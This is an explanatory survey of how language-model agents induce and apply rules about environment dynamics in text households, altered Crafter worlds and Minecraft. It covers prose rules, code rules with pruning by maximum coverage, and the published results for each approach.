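# How language-model agents learn the rules of an environment by acting in it, and where those rules fail

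## What it means to learn the rules of an environment

A language-model agent is software in which a large language model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies tools, memory and a procedure for acting. Such agents play games, do chores in simulated houses, operate websites and, less often, control robots. Many of these environments come without instructions. The agent knows which actions it can try, but not when they fail or what side effects they have, and it has to find out by acting.

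An agent has to learn the environment dynamics, meaning what happens next given the present state and the action taken. A mechanic is one regularity within the dynamics, such as which rocks a stone pickaxe can mine or what a creature does when the player comes near. A rule is an explicit statement that under certain conditions an action has a certain outcome. In one line of research, agents write down such rules as they act and use them to predict and plan, while the language model stays frozen, meaning its weights do not change. Most of the experiments took place in text worlds, grid games and simulated households, and there is less evidence from robots.

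### A household in text

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turned household tasks from a visual benchmark into text games, which later studies of agents often use. The agent reads a short description of a room and types commands such as "go to countertop 1" or "open drawer 5". The six types of task are putting an object somewhere, putting two of a kind somewhere, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it in its place. ALFWorld has 3,553 training tasks and two test sets. The 140 "seen" test tasks take place in rooms that also occur in training, with the objects rearranged. The 134 "unseen" tasks, which have become the usual test, take place in rooms that do not occur in training.

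The game engine stores the state as a complete list of facts. In one example from Shridhar and colleagues, the player stands at a microwave, which is closed and contains a mug. The agent reads only an observation, in this case a line reporting that the microwave is closed, with no mention of the mug. This gap between the state and what the agent can observe is called partial observability. If the agent then opens the microwave, the engine replaces the fact "closed" with "open", and the new observation lists the mug. One recorded step (observation, action, next observation) is a transition, and a sequence of transitions from one stretch of acting is a trajectory.

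In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) model the environment as a function T, so that an action a turns the state s into a new state s′ = T(s, a). The agent knows neither the full state nor T. It has only its history of transitions to learn from, and it should finish its task in as few actions as possible. If outcomes are partly random, a probability distribution P(s′ | s, a) replaces T. An ALFWorld agent is told its goal in plain words, but in the games that Zeng and colleagues study, the agent must also discover the condition for winning.

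### From a failed action to a different plan

Suppose an agent has to put two mugs on a desk. It arrives at the microwave holding one mug, opens the door, sees the second mug and tries to take it. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens", as it does after every failed action, so the agent can't tell from this failure alone whether it mistyped the mug's name, the mug can't be moved, or its full hand is the obstacle. Whether the evidence can single out one rule is the problem of identifiability. If the agent puts the first mug down, tries again and succeeds, it has two transitions that differ in one relevant respect. From these, a language model can propose the general rule that taking an object fails when the hand already holds something. This step from particular transitions to a general rule is called rule induction, and the empty hand is a precondition of taking. *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and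 colleagues, 2025) lists this rule among those its agent learned in ALFWorld.

The rule starts to matter when the agent predicts the result of an action before taking it. A world model is whatever the agent uses to make this prediction. It can be a frozen language model, which takes the current observation and a candidate action and describes what will follow. The model could easily predict that picking up the second mug will succeed, since people often carry two. WALL-E 2.0 then runs the learned rule on the same observation and action, and if the two disagree, the rule's result overrides the model's prediction. The rule also returns a short explanation and a suggestion, in this case to put down the current item first. The agent then proposes another action, which is checked the same way, up to a fixed number of attempts. Here it decides to carry the first mug to the desk and come back for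 the second, without having wasted a move in the house.

When a false rule stops an agent from taking an action, it also stops the agent from collecting the transitions that would refute the rule.

### What the model already knows

An agent built on a language model starts with some knowledge of how its environment works. Shridhar and colleagues point out that much ordinary knowledge carries over to an unfamiliar house. For example, apples are usually in the kitchen, and they can be washed in a sink but not in a refrigerator. Zhou and colleagues found that their language model already covered most of the common dynamics, so a few learned rules were enough to improve its predictions considerably. This is to be expected in ALFWorld, where microwaves heat things and refrigerators cool them, as they do in real houses.

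The same knowledge misleads an agent when the environment departs from it. In *Mars*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) altered the mechanics of a survival game so that, for instance, cows might attack the player or mining stone might yield diamonds. They scored agents on 22 achievements, using a formula that gives weight to the rare ones. A GPT-4 agent that alternated written reasoning with actions scored 8.0% in the ordinary game and 1.3% in a world with altered survival and crafting rules.

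A harder world could cause part of such a fall, but this altered world seems to have been no harder to master for a learner without expectations. In the same experiments, DreamerV3, a system that learns from scratch and brings no common sense to the game, did about as well in the altered world (15.9%) as in the ordinary one (14.2%). It had a million steps of training in each, so its scores are not directly comparable with the other system's. Some altered worlds are harder even for DreamerV3, whose score fell to 4.0% when Tang and colleagues also changed the terrain.

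GPT-4 is an old model, and the size of the drop may not carry over to current ones, but the mechanism behind it is more general. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models have a poor sense of where their knowledge ends, which makes them overconfident in situations far from their training data. An agent that is sure cows are food has no reason to test that belief cautiously.

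### Why the rules sit outside the model

An alternative is to retrain the model on what happened, which works well with enough data. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that predict in text, cites experiments in which models trained to predict the next state were about 99% accurate one step ahead in environments such as ALFWorld. The gains from more data levelled off only at around 20,000 trajectories, which is between five and six for every training task in ALFWorld. An agent that has just entered an unfamiliar environment has only one trajectory, or a handful.

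Written rules are also easier to correct. Ahmed and colleagues note that one part of a program can be changed after one or a few new observations, while a neural network's internal representations do not allow such local edits. A person can also read a rule and check it against the record. An agent could instead keep the raw trajectories in the model's context, but Zhou and colleagues object to the memory this takes. According to Zeng and colleagues, ordinary notes degrade as the harness compresses the context and rewrites the memory.

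Written rules are the better choice only in some environments. Li and colleagues recommend code where the dynamics are fixed and can be described exactly, and training where they are open-ended and data is plentiful. Where the dynamics are open-ended but data is scarce, the option is a frozen model working from its prompt, which remains prone to invented predictions and poorly calibrated confidence. The approaches can also be used in sequence. *EvoBelief* (2026), which describes an agent that records the evidence for each of its beliefs, proposes that beliefs that pass their tests could later be added to a model's weights.

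### The forms a rule can take

The free-hand rule can take any of four forms. It can be prose, an English sentence in the language model's prompt that the model may or may not apply. It can be a code rule, a short function that receives the state and the proposed action and returns "fail" if the action is "take" and the hand is full. It can be a logical rule, which pairs conditions with effects in a fixed notation, for example take(X): hand-empty, reachable(X) → in-hand(X), not hand-empty, where X is any object. Or it can be a few lines in a program model, a world model written entirely as executable code that computes the next state for every action.

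Moving a rule from one form to another can change it. In the prose version of one ALFWorld rule that Zhou and colleagues print, heating fails unless the object is inside the appliance. A language model turned that sentence into code that instead checks whether the agent is at the appliance and holding the object. The code is closer to how ALFWorld works, since the agent there heats what it is carrying. The change did no harm here, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that.

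### Before language models

Programs learned rules of this kind long before language models could write them. In *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2007) used a simulated gripper that stacks blocks. Their logical rules attach a probability to each outcome and group events too messy to describe, such as a toppling tower, under a "noise" outcome. The learning program searched for the set of rules that made the recorded transitions most probable, with a penalty for complexity. A planner using these rules performed nearly as well as a person directing the gripper. However, the learning program could see the full state, an assumption the researchers called "ultimately indefensible", and it trained on randomly generated examples, so it did not have to explore.

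Theory-based reinforcement learning added exploration. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, an agent that learns the rules of a video game as a short program and seeks out contact between kinds of objects it has not yet seen touch. In 79 of 90 games, its learning efficiency, which combines levels completed with steps taken, was between one-tenth and ten times that of human players. EMPA needed a symbolic description of the screen, and its rule language covered little beyond what happens when objects collide. Ahmed and colleagues adapted the approach by having a language model write the rules in Python, which removes most of the limits on what a rule can express.

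### Four meanings of "generalise"

A rule's scope is the range of objects and situations for which evidence supports it. Authors who say that a rule or an agent generalises may mean any of four things.

The mildest kind of generalisation is to new objects, as when an agent learns the free-hand rule from mugs and applies it to plates. Variables such as the X above make this possible. Pasula and colleagues found that rules with variables predicted more accurately than rules about named blocks when both were learned from the same number of examples. Rules with variables can also be too general. The simulated gripper could handle only medium-sized blocks, so a rule about lifting "any block" would have been false.

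When an agent generalises to new layouts or states, the dynamics stay the same but the arrangement differs. ALFWorld's 134 unseen tasks test this with new rooms in which taking, opening and heating work as they did before. Tsividis and colleagues tested it with new levels of the same game. Planning also requires this generalisation, though less obviously, because a planner, the procedure that searches for a sequence of actions using the world model, can lead the agent into states that no earlier trajectory visited.

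New combinations of mechanics are harder, because the agent cannot learn how mechanics interact by observing each one alone. In another of the block worlds that Pasula and colleagues used, painting a block can wet the gripper, and a wet gripper is more likely to fail at lifting. An agent that had practised painting and, separately, lifting with a dry gripper would have a sound rule for each but still mispredict a lift after painting.

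When the dynamics change, the rule itself becomes false. If an update gave the household agent a second hand, the free-hand rule, which used to save moves, would block good ones. Such a change while the agent is in use is called drift, and the agent can cope with it only by noticing that the rule has failed and replacing it. The altered worlds of Tang and colleagues are a related test, but each world's rules stay fixed, and the expectations that fail are the ones the language model learned in training.

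## Rules written in prose: the Mars experiments

The simplest way for an agent to keep a rule is to write it as an English sentence and add it to the model's prompt. Tang and colleagues tried this, using a method they call Induction from Reflection, in Mars, a survival game they made by altering the mechanics of Crafter. Hafner (2021) introduced Crafter in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* as a smaller and faster game similar to Minecraft.

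### Crafter

Crafter takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves arranged differently in each episode. The player sees only the surrounding area, nine cells wide and seven high, and less at night. Food, water and rest run down over time, and the player loses health once any of them reaches zero. Zombies attack on the grass and skeletons shoot arrows in the caves. An episode ends when the player dies or after 10,000 steps.

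The player has 17 actions. They cover moving, sleeping, placing objects, making tools and a general "interact" action, which mines, attacks or drinks depending on what is in front of the player. Trying to make a tool without the right materials has no effect, and the player gets no explanation, as in ALFWorld.

There are 22 achievements. Some stand alone, such as drinking water, while others form long chains. For example, mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which takes wood, coal and iron to make, with a table and a furnace nearby. The furnace takes stone, and mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe.

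Hafner defined two measures, and Tang and colleagues use both. The reward is 1 point for each achievement the first time the player unlocks it in an episode, plus or minus 0.1 for every health point regained or lost. A player starts with nine health points, so death costs 0.9 in total, and a player who dies with a reward of 0.1 has unlocked exactly one achievement. The score combines the success rates for all 22 achievements:

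S = exp( (1/22) · Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

Here sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocked achievement i. Because of the logarithm, going from 0% to 1% on diamonds adds about 13 times as much to the sum as going from 90% to 95% on wood. Hafner intended this weighting, because a first diamond shows that an agent has explored further, while collecting wood slightly more often does not. The score is noisy when there are few episodes. Over nine episodes, a single lucky diamond raises a score of 7% to about 8%. Human experts in Hafner's study averaged a reward of 14.3 and a score of 50.5%.

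### The altered worlds

Tang and colleagues change three kinds of mechanic. Terrain changes affect where things are and what happens to a player who walks on them, so coal may turn up in grassland and lava may be safe. Survival changes affect creatures, food and drink. In the survival world they tested, cows are inedible and shoot arrows, while zombies are good to eat. Task dependency changes affect what a block yields, which tool it takes and what the player needs to build things.

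In the world with changed task dependencies, stone yields diamonds and can be mined without a tool, diamond blocks yield coal, coal yields iron, and grass yields wood. A table takes two diamonds to make. A player who knows these rules collects wood from the grass and diamonds from the stone, places a table, makes a wooden pickaxe and uses it to get iron from coal. With coal from a diamond block, the player can then make an iron pickaxe, the only tool that can cut down a tree. Trees yield stone, so the stone pickaxe comes after the iron one. A player used to ordinary Crafter would start at a tree and get nothing.

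Random changes could make a game impossible to finish, so Tang and colleagues restrict them and add no new objects. Every item must have at least one source, every tool must have a use, and if one event drains a resource, another must restore it. A program searches the tree of requirements for deadlocks, such as wood that can only be cut with a wooden pickaxe. Other programs check that the player can reach every item and that the world has enough material for all the achievements, including material that grows back. Finally, skilled Crafter players tried the seven altered worlds chosen for the experiments and reached rewards of 16 to 18 after five episodes of practice.

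### Induction from Reflection

The agent is a frozen GPT-4 in several roles, each with its own prompt. It reads a text version of the screen that lists nearby objects with their coordinates, the player's condition and the inventory. A proposer picks the next achievement to attempt. A planner splits it into subgoals, such as mining one tree, placing a table and making a pickaxe. A controller then works on one subgoal at a time, choosing single actions until it declares the subgoal a success or failure, or runs out of time.

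At that point, whatever the outcome, the harness gives the model the recent trajectory and prompts it to identify a game mechanism that could explain it. The model writes a few sentences of reasoning and then a one-sentence rule. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the player has been mining stone for a long time without getting any, and the rule is that stone cannot be mined by hand. The harness stores the new rule in a rule library and includes it in later prompts to the proposer, planner and controller. If the plan as a whole fails, the model also writes an explanation of the failure and a new plan.

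This procedure adds rules to the library without testing them first. Even the worked example goes beyond its evidence, since a block that yields nothing by hand might also yield nothing with a pickaxe.

The agent also has a skill library, a second memory that stores complete, successful plans for the planner to reuse in similar situations. Tang and colleagues took the idea from two Minecraft agents, Voyager and JARVIS-1, and simplified it. They also tested an agent that has the skill library but writes no rules. Comparing it with Induction from Reflection shows what the written rules contribute.

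### The results

The experiments covered ordinary Crafter and seven altered worlds, with nine trials per world for each language-model method. These methods all used the same January 2024 version of GPT-4. The two agents with libraries had five learning episodes. ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions, had only a short window of recent steps. DreamerV3 trained for a million steps in each world and is included only as a reference. The table gives average rewards.

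| World | ReAct | Skill library | Induction from Reflection | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (ordinary Crafter) | 7.7 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Terrain | 7.4 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Survival | 6.4 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Task dependencies | 5.0 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Terrain and survival | 6.7 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Terrain and task dependencies | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Survival and task dependencies | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 9.6 |
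| All three | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 5.1 |

Induction from Reflection scores 9.0 in the default world, 5.6 with changed task dependencies, and 0.1, or about one achievement per life, with all three changes. It averages 5.5 over the seven altered worlds, compared with 4.2 for the skill library alone and 4.6 for ReAct. A much smaller model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, also did better with Induction from Reflection than with ReAct (2.9 against 1.7), so the benefit is not limited to GPT-4.

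Adding written rules to the skill library helped most when task dependencies changed, raising the reward from 1.5 to 5.6, and when terrain and survival changed together, raising it from 3.0 to 6.8. When only terrain or only survival changed, the agent with rules did no better than the agent without them. Tang and colleagues attribute the skill library's collapse under changed task dependencies to the fact that it kept only plans that worked. In one case, the plan was to mine a tree for wood, but the controller happened to mine grass on the way, and the grass produced the wood. The plan to mine the tree was stored as a success and the planner kept sending the agent to trees, whereas a rule about grass would have recorded the real source of the wood.

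Induction from Reflection improved modestly on ReAct. ReAct carried nothing over from earlier episodes, yet it scored within a point of Induction from Reflection in several worlds and slightly higher with all three changes.

Habits from earlier training also hinder learners that were never trained on text, such as DreamerV3. When Tang and colleagues trained it only in ordinary Crafter and then moved it to the world with changed task dependencies, it scored 3.0, compared with 8.8 when it was trained in that world.

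### False rules and unused rules

Reward is an indirect measure of what an agent has learned, because an agent with good rules can still score poorly if it meets a zombie. Tang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 compare the rule library with the true rules of each world. After five episodes, at most 68% of the stored rules were correct, and the library covered at most 28% of the true rules. Some correct rules were of little use, such as the rule that the player can move left on a path. The agent learned terrain rules most easily, then survival rules, and had the most trouble with task dependencies.

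Many of the gaps exist because the agent never ran the relevant test. In one world, diamond blocks yield coal and can be mined without a tool, but the model assumed that mining them requires an iron pickaxe, so the agent did not try without one. Other errors arose even when the agent had seen the evidence. After it mined a diamond block and received coal, the model relied on its prior assumptions about diamonds and wrote that interacting with a diamond block collects the diamond.

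A third difficulty is that an agent learns little by repeating an action. In a world where drinking requires a sapling, the agent repeatedly tried to drink, and in its reflection it noted only that further attempts would probably change nothing. To find the missing condition, it would have had to vary something else, such as what it was carrying.

The model also sometimes failed to use correct rules. In one episode it inferred that a table requires two diamonds, but its next plan was to mine grass for more wood and then place the table, with no step for getting diamonds. Zhou and colleagues see this as a general weakness of rules written in prose, which influence the model only through the prompt and affect it less predictably when they contradict its prior knowledge.

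Tang and colleagues measured the two problems separately by giving ReAct the true rules. This raised its reward from 1.5 to 4.9 in the world with changed survival and task dependencies, but only from 7.7 to 7.9 in the default world. Knowing the rules closed about half of the reward gap between the two worlds. The remaining gap probably combines failures to apply the rules with the greater difficulty of the altered world, and the experiment can't separate these two causes.

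They also tried the opposite, adding the rules of ordinary Crafter to ReAct's prompt. GPT-4 already knew most of these rules, answering 81% of 72 quiz questions correctly, and adding them made little difference in most worlds. But with changed task dependencies, the reward fell from 5.0 to 1.8. Spelling out the familiar rules seems to have made it harder for the agent to abandon them.

### Does each further change make matters worse?

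Tang and colleagues say that the decline depends on both the type and the number of changes. The worst result comes from the world with all three changes, but otherwise the number of changes predicts the score poorly. Induction from Reflection earned 6.9 with terrain and task dependencies changed together, and 5.6 with only task dependencies changed. The difference is small compared with the variation between trials (standard deviations of 1.8 and 2.9), so it may be chance, but there is no evidence that adding the terrain change lowered the score.

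Each type of change, and each combination, is represented by only one world, and the combined worlds do not include all the changes made in the simpler ones. When terrain and task dependencies both change, the task dependencies are milder, and blocks that look like coal, iron or diamond still yield those materials. When only task dependencies change, none of these blocks yields the material it looks like. Comparing the two worlds is therefore partly a comparison of easy and hard task dependencies.

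The world with all three changes also leaves those blocks unchanged, and its settings suggest other reasons for the low rewards. Stepping into water is fatal. Drinking it requires a sapling, getting a sapling requires a wooden pickaxe, and making the pickaxe requires both a table and a furnace. Lava is safe to drink and requires nothing, but an agent with ordinary common sense would be unlikely to try it. An agent could write down several of these rules correctly and still die of thirst before combining them. DreamerV3 also did badly in this world, so misleading common sense cannot be the only difficulty.

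Testing whether the number of changes itself matters would require adding changes to the same world one at a time and repeating this over many worlds. Mars can generate such worlds, but the published results do not include that experiment.

### Stating hidden rules during play: TTExplore

These results come from a 2024 model, and the leaderboard kept by Tang and colleagues lists only the methods from their original experiments. Zhou and colleagues later reported that WALL-E 2.0, which uses code rules, earned an average reward of 6.7 over the altered worlds. Induction from Reflection still scored higher in all three worlds with two changes, though in one of them by only 0.1.

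Work on prose rules has continued in other environments. *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes TTExplore, which splits the agent into an actor and a thinker. The actor works like ReAct. After every six steps, the thinker reads the whole trajectory and writes a summary of progress, a guess at the hidden rules behind recent failures, and a new plan. This text stays in the actor's context for the rest of the episode. In ALFWorld, for example, the thinker might state that the agent cannot hold two objects, early enough for the actor to use the rule in the same episode. Induction from Reflection also lets an agent use a rule immediately, but it builds its library of rules over several episodes.

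The thinker is a 7-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues trained in advance for this role, and its weights stay fixed during play. Reasoning is difficult to judge directly, so they judged it by its consequences. The thinker wrote several alternative thoughts at the same point in a task, and an actor continued from each one. A thought received a reward of 1 if the actor then made progress and 0 if it did not. Each training run contained only one thought, because training tended to collapse when many thoughts shared the credit for one result.

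The researchers tested the system on household tasks, science experiments, grid navigation, planning puzzles and text adventures, scoring progress from 0 to 100. Adding the thinker raised the average score from 27.8 to 46.7 for an actor based on LLaMA3-8B and from 40.9 to 54.3 for one based on Qwen2.5-7B. The system took about 1.4 times as long to run as ReAct. Reflexion, which has the agent reflect on a failure and then retry the task, reached a similar average but took 4.7 times as long as ReAct.

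The thinker had trained on the household and science tasks, so part of the gain there may come from rules it had already seen. The three kinds of task it had not trained on are better evidence. Both actors improved by 11 to 16 points in navigation and text adventures, but in the planning puzzles the LLaMA actor's score stayed level and the Qwen actor's score fell from 25.4 to 20.9.

It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from correct rules. The training reward depends only on whether the actor got further after reading a rule, not on whether the rule is true. Chen and colleagues found that actors with a thinker repeated themselves less and tried a wider range of actions. A wrong rule could have the same effect if it gets the actor out of a loop. Most of these environments follow common sense, and the actors are small models from 2024, so the results do not show how well the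 method would work in a world like Mars.

### Current models in unfamiliar games

The best evidence on current models comes from *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents play each game five or ten times and may carry what they learned from one episode to the next. The strongest current models come much closer to people here than GPT-4 did in Mars. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0 out of 100 over all its episodes, more than the best human player (53.5), although that player's best attempts scored higher (84.3 against 80.1).

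The same experiments compared ways of carrying experience from one episode to the next, with the language model held fixed. With Kimi K3, putting the complete record of earlier episodes in the prompt averaged 48.0, while prose lessons in the style of Reflexion averaged 40.4. With Claude Opus 5, the two methods were about equal (48.2 and 48.8). A third method, similar to a skill library, stored workflows from successful episodes only and did worse than the other two with both models.

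According to Li and colleagues, the full record worked better because a written rule can preserve a mistake after the evidence against it is gone. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, one agent saw a single combination fail and wrote a rule to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. With the original record, the agent could have seen that only one combination had failed. But a full record takes up more of the context as episodes accumulate, and in the test with Opus 5 it gave no advantage.

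Familiar knowledge also still interferes with learning new rules. In *SciGame* (2026), agents had to discover scientific laws, some of them altered to contradict the real ones. On altered laws from recent papers, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 9.7% of episodes when given preset observations and in 16.7% when it chose its own experiments. For GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, choosing its own experiments lowered the rate from 8.3% to 1.4%. Choosing experiments helps only an agent that knows what to test. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) points to the same difficulty in Minecraft tasks that require agents to discover a mechanic and then use it. The best models solved 26% of these tasks, and the main obstacle for the strongest ones was increasingly recognising what they did not yet know.

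## Code rules that correct a language model's predictions: WALL-E

In Mars, many of the false rules came from the language model's expectations, and a correct rule in the prompt did not always change what the agent did. WALL-E, an agent by Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, addresses both problems by learning from the model's prediction errors. The frozen model first predicts what an action will do. The harness compares the prediction with what happened, and the model writes rules to account for the differences. These rules end up as short Python functions, which override the model's predictions whenever they apply.

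Zhou, Zhou and colleagues introduced the method in *WALL-E* (2024) and tested it in Minecraft and ALFWorld. In the 2025 version, WALL-E 2.0, they added two more kinds of knowledge and a test in the Mars environment. This version appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, also under the title *WALL-E*.

### From a wrong prediction to a code rule

The world model predicts whether an action will succeed and what the next state will look like. The harness checks only the first prediction against the actual outcome, because the details of the next state are harder to predict and partly random. A misprediction is therefore a transition in which the model expected success and the action failed, or the other way round.

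The language model then writes new action rules in English, based on the real transitions and the rules it already has. Zhou and colleagues instruct it to state only the conditions under which an action fails and not to name any particular item or tool. It must also include a way to check each rule, such as looking for "table" in the list of nearby objects.

WALL-E 2.0 also builds two graphs, which the 2024 version lacked. The knowledge graph records requirements as labelled links between things. For example, a wooden sword requires a table, and a table consumes two pieces of wood. The scene graph records places, what the agent has seen in them and which ones it hasn't explored. An ALFWorld agent observes only its current location, so the scene graph serves as its memory of the house.

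Next, the model translates this knowledge into Python functions. Each function takes the state, the proposed action and, where needed, one of the graphs. It returns success or failure, an explanation and, if the action fails, a suggestion. Some functions go beyond the environment's dynamics. One ALFWorld function returns "failed" if the agent, with its hand free, heads for a place it has already searched without finding the target. The agent could still walk there, so this rule is advice about searching, written as a prediction.

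Other functions depend on the language model more than they appear to. One checks whether the player has the materials for a tool, but it gets the list of materials from the language model. If an altered world uses a different recipe, the model may well still return the ordinary one. A similar function instead reads the recipe from the knowledge graph, which is built from the agent's own transitions.

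### Pruning the rules

Zhou and colleagues ask the model for as many rules as possible, so some of the rules it writes are false or redundant. The harness therefore runs every rule's function on the recorded transitions. A rule is active on a transition if its conditions apply there, and the harness deletes any rule that is wrong even once while active.

This standard suits a game in which the same action always has the same result, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it can't handle chance. In Mars, for example, gathering resources at night often fails because of hostile creatures but sometimes works, and their procedure typically treats such cases as failures.

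The agent also can't delete a false rule until it has met an exception. For example, Zhou and colleagues list a rule for Mars that mining a plant always fails. Eating a ripe plant is one of the 22 achievements, and the agent presumably does this by mining the plant, since it has no separate command for eating. If it has tried to mine only unripe plants, every attempt will have confirmed the rule.

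From the rules that remain, the harness selects those that correct the most errors. Let D(r) be the set of mispredictions that rule r corrects. The task is to choose a set R of at most l rules that maximises

| ⋃ D(r) |, taken over all r in R

which is the number of mispredictions that at least one chosen rule corrects. Computer scientists call this the maximum coverage problem. Finding the best set can take very long when there are many rules, so the harness uses a greedy algorithm. It takes the rule that corrects the most mispredictions, crosses those off, then takes the rule that corrects the most of what is left. It stops when it has l rules or when no rule adds anything.

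This invented example has five mispredictions and four rules. The model wrongly expected the first four actions to succeed and the fifth, mining the diamond block by hand, to fail.

| Misprediction | A: making a tool fails unless a table is nearby | B: making a tool fails if there is no table nearby or materials are missing | C: mining iron fails without a stone pickaxe | D: placing a sapling fails in front of a table |
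|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Make a wooden pickaxe, no table nearby | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| 2. Make a stone pickaxe, no table nearby | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| 3. Make a wooden sword, no wood | | ✓ | | |
| 4. Mine iron with a wooden pickaxe | | | ✓ | |
| 5. Mine a diamond block by hand | | | | |

The algorithm first picks B, which corrects three mispredictions. B already corrects every misprediction that A would, so the algorithm next picks C, which corrects one more. It leaves out D, which may be true, because the model already predicts those cases correctly. Together, B and C correct four of the five mispredictions. If l were 1, the algorithm would pick only B. A set chosen greedily always corrects at least 63% as many mispredictions as the best set of the same size.

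Coverage alone would be a dangerous criterion, because a rule under which every action fails would correct all four wrongly predicted successes and beat B in the first round. Only the earlier check, which includes transitions where actions succeeded, removes that rule. *RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead prunes by description length, removing a rule if the benefit of a shorter rule set outweighs the loss of that rule's corrections.

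### One action in the planning loop

Zhou and colleagues base the planner on model-predictive control, a method from engineering. At each time t, a controller looks for the actions over the next few steps that maximise

E[ Σ γⁱ F(ŝₜ₊ᵢ₊₁) ]

where ŝ is a predicted state, F is the reward for reaching it and γ is a factor that makes later rewards count for less. The controller carries out only the first action and then plans again from the new state. Ordinary versions try out many sequences of actions. WALL-E does not calculate this sum. A language model proposes an action from its general knowledge, and the world model checks it. In both Mars and ALFWorld, the check covers just one step.

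Suppose the agent is standing in grassland with plenty of wood but no table nearby, and it proposes to make a wooden pickaxe. The language model takes the wood into account and predicts success, but the function for making tools finds no "table" among the nearby objects. The function's result overrides the prediction, and the agent gets a suggestion to move closer to a table.

Since there is no table to move to, the agent proposes to place one. This is correct because players in Mars build a table on the spot from their materials. But one of the functions that Zhou and colleagues print would reject the action. In the English version of the rule, placing an item fails if the player lacks the required materials. The Python version instead checks whether the item itself is in the inventory. A table is never in the inventory, so the function rejects the action and suggests collecting or crafting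 a table first.

The loop can recover from such mistakes because, after a fixed number of rejections, the harness carries out the agent's latest proposal anyway. If that proposal is to place the table, the action succeeds, and the new transition contradicts the false rule, which the harness can then delete. It is unclear whether the false rule affected the published results. Zhou and colleagues list nine rules for Mars, but the full set in one of their experiments had six, so the list probably combines several runs.

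### What the rules contribute

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the rules improve predictions by having the language model predict the transitions in a set of test trajectories without any rules and collecting its mistakes. The cover rate is the share of these mistakes that the learned knowledge corrects. Over five learning episodes in Mars, it rose from 0 to 92.3%, while the mean reward over the altered worlds rose from 3.6 to 6.7. Adding a skill library to the same base agent raised the reward only to 4.5. The cover rate leaves out transitions that the model predicted correctly without help, so it does not count any new errors the rules introduced there.

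They also varied where the agent used the rules. The table combines these results for Mars with Zhou and colleagues' earlier results for the 2024 version of WALL-E in Minecraft. In the Minecraft tests, the agent had ten minutes to obtain items ranging from wooden tools to redstone devices.

| Setup | Mars reward | Mars score | Minecraft success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without a world model or rules | 3.6 | 4.0% | 37% |
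| Language model as world model, no rules | 3.8 | 4.1% | 38% |
| Rules in the agent's prompt | 5.5 | 7.4% | 61% |
| Rules in the world model | 6.7 | 15.3% | 69% |
| Rules in both | 6.3 | 13.1% | 67% |

Having a language model check each action makes almost no difference if it has no rules, so the extra check alone doesn't explain the improvement. Putting the rules in the prompt gives about three-quarters of the full gain in Minecraft and about three-fifths in Mars. The smaller share in Mars fits the idea that a model follows written rules less reliably when they contradict its prior knowledge, as they often do there. However, the two tests used different versions of WALL-E, so the comparison is only suggestive.

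In Minecraft, the 2024 version also did better than GITM, an agent that keeps earlier trajectories in its prompt and succeeded in 54% of tasks. WALL-E revised its plans about 16 times per task and used roughly 60,000 tokens, compared with 25 revisions and 75,000 tokens for GITM. Checking each action takes extra computation, but in the harder tasks the agent saved more than that by failing less.

Without pruning, the agent's reward in Mars was 1.5, lower than the 3.6 it earned with no rules at all. With pruning, keeping only the single best rule gave 4.3, three rules gave 5.7, five gave 6.2 and all six gave 6.7. In their conference slides, Zhou and colleagues describe pruning as verification plus maximum coverage, and the experiment removed both together. A true but redundant rule should not change any prediction, so false rules probably caused most of the drop. If so, deleting rules that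 make mistakes matters more than choosing the smallest set.

The graphs also contributed. The reward was 5.1 with action rules but no graphs, and 4.4 with graphs but no action rules.

### ALFWorld, then and now

For ALFWorld, Zhou and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 and learned the rules on the training tasks. The 2024 version of WALL-E solved 95% of the 134 test tasks after six rounds of learning. The 2025 version solved 98%, or about four more tasks, after four rounds. The abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings also gives 98%. RAFA, an agent that plans with a language model's existing knowledge and learns no rules, had already reached 95%, so ALFWorld is not a demanding test of learning unfamiliar mechanics.

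In *RPMS* (Yuan, Yuan and Xie, 2026), the agent receives rules in its prompt, along with memories of earlier episodes that the harness filters by whether they fit the current situation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, it solved all but two of the test tasks (98.5%) in a single attempt each, which leaves little room for improvement on them. The same model solved 86.6% with plain ReAct. People wrote the rules, so the result is not evidence that an agent can learn them. But it shows that rules in a prompt can be enough for a capable model in a familiar setting.

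Smaller models benefit more from the rules but still score lower than larger ones. Llama 3.1 8B had a success rate of 35.8% with ReAct, 50.7% with the rules, and 59.7% with both rules and memories. Without the rules, the memories raised the overall rate to 41.0% but lowered success at examining an object under a lamp from 55.6% to 11.1%. Yuan and colleagues attribute such losses to advice that does not fit the situation. With both rules and memories, the success rate on these lamp tasks was 66.7%.

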